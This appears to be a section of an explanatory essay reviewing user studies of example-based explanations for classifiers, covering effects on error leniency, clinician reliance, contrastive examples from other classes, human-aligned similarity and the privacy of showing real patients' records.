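Seeing similar training examples can make people more lenient about a classifier's errors. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which people judged a classifier's answers with or without such examples, at error rates from 3% to 60%. The examples affected only how people saw the errors. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) says that participants still recognised misread digits as mistakes but rated them as less incorrect. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. Trust fell as the error rate rose above 4%.

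Some leniency is reasonable for an understandable mistake, such as the 6 that looked like a 0. But these participants could read the digits and see the mistakes. Bill's resemblance to Joe may influence Joe's doctor much more, because the doctor can't see whether the prediction is wrong.

Ford and Keane tested how well people judge a classifier's labels when they don't know the domain. They showed 96 English speakers familiar numerals and numerals in Kannada, an Indian script, each with the classifier's label and three nearest neighbours. For both scripts, 43% of the labels were wrong. With Kannada, participants took longer and had more difficulty telling correct labels from wrong ones. Everyone saw examples, so we can't tell from this study whether the examples helped, but three neighbours were not enough to make up for being unfamiliar with the script.

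### Clinicians using examples

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images without help from a model, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The model was a prototype network that compares parts of images, and the explanation showed these comparisons with heat maps.

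| Measure | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate greatly reduced clinicians' error (by 1.47 standard deviations). The explanation's further effect was small (0.26) and not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the explanations always came last. The explanations slightly but significantly raised clinicians' confidence. They didn't significantly change trust or appropriate reliance, which is the share of cases in which a clinician followed the model when it was better or didn't follow it when it was worse.

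The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. With explanations, they ignored a better estimate from the model more often than they followed a worse one.

Explanations affect people very differently, which the averages don't show. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after they saw explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit.

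A larger experiment with doctors used citations instead of similar cases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77% when it had one. Those whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation and 35% when it had one. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, but a well-matched patient such as Bill could plausibly make a wrong prediction more credible in the same way.

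*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a clinical study of written and visual explanations, found that explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the AI's advice and did harm when it didn't. This suggests that when a prediction is wrong, the training examples shown to explain it should be visibly poor matches, as they were for the bee eater. Clinicians need such a signal because they often can't tell good advice from bad, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research.

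### Examples from other classes

Showing examples of the alternatives can help users spot a wrong prediction. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 60 lay users who accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for bird photographs. Users were right 54.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when they saw five images of the predicted species. When they instead saw one image from each of the five most likely species, they were right 64.6% of the time and accepted fewer wrong labels.

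Poché and colleagues warn that a similar example can confuse users if the model gives it a different prediction. The bird experiment suggests that such examples can help when the user knows they represent alternatives. Joe's doctor could look at the most similar patient who died and the most similar survivor. SimplEx won't always supply both, because it gives weight only to patients who improve the match.

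*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) chooses training examples according to the user's purpose. It sorts them by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches the predicted one. For a correct prediction, the user sees supporting examples with either label. For an ambiguous one, the user sees supporting and opposing examples, and for a wrong one, examples of every kind. This suits an engineer investigating a known mistake. Joe's doctor doesn't know whether the prediction is right, so the safest choice is to treat it as ambiguous.

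These studies provide little evidence about the best number of examples. The bird experiment kept the number at five and still produced a ten-point difference, so the choice of examples matters. In the same paper, a second network compares each photograph with its neighbours to correct the classifier. Using two or three images per species instead of one raised its accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.8%. People may gain more from extra images, but each one takes them time. SimplEx needed about five examples for a close match, but a doctor may be able to usefully compare more or fewer.

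### Seeing the same similarity

An example can help only if the user can see what it has in common with the new case. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* that a network can separate butterflies from moths very well and still select neighbours that look quite different from the new image to people. They therefore asked people which of two images looked more like a third, and trained a network both to classify images and to reproduce these judgements.

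Lay participants then saw the nearest example from each class, without the model's prediction, and classified the new image themselves. With the new network's examples, they were correct on 79.1% of chest X-rays when deciding whether they showed pneumonia, which was 15.3% higher than with an ordinary network's examples. For butterflies and moths, the improvement was 34.8% over the ordinary network and 17.8% over a random baseline. The ordinary network's nearest neighbours thus helped participants less than the random baseline did, even though they accurately showed what that network treated as similar.

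Liu and colleagues warn that using a separate model to find examples that people consider similar would persuade people instead of justifying the prediction, because the examples would no longer reflect how the original network made it. Using a separate model would, however, be easier than changing the original network.

One of their simulations shows how well examples can persuade. They showed a simulated viewer the nearest example with the predicted label and the farthest example with the other label. The viewer compared only tail length and texture, which had nothing to do with the right answer. It still classified every image correctly with the new network's examples, because they steered it to the network's prediction, which was always right. With a less accurate network, examples chosen this way would lead people to repeat its mistakes, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that users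 have understood the examples.

### Showing real patients

Using Bill to explain Joe's prediction means showing someone Bill's record. Crabbé and colleagues used private datasets from which the patients' identities had been removed. Even without a name, an unusual combination of age, treatment, tumour stage and outcome might identify a patient to someone who knows him. This is less of a problem when doctors use their own patients as the corpus, because they can already see those records. A company that included training patients' records with its model would be showing them to strangers, so it would need permission or a corpus of patients who had agreed to this.
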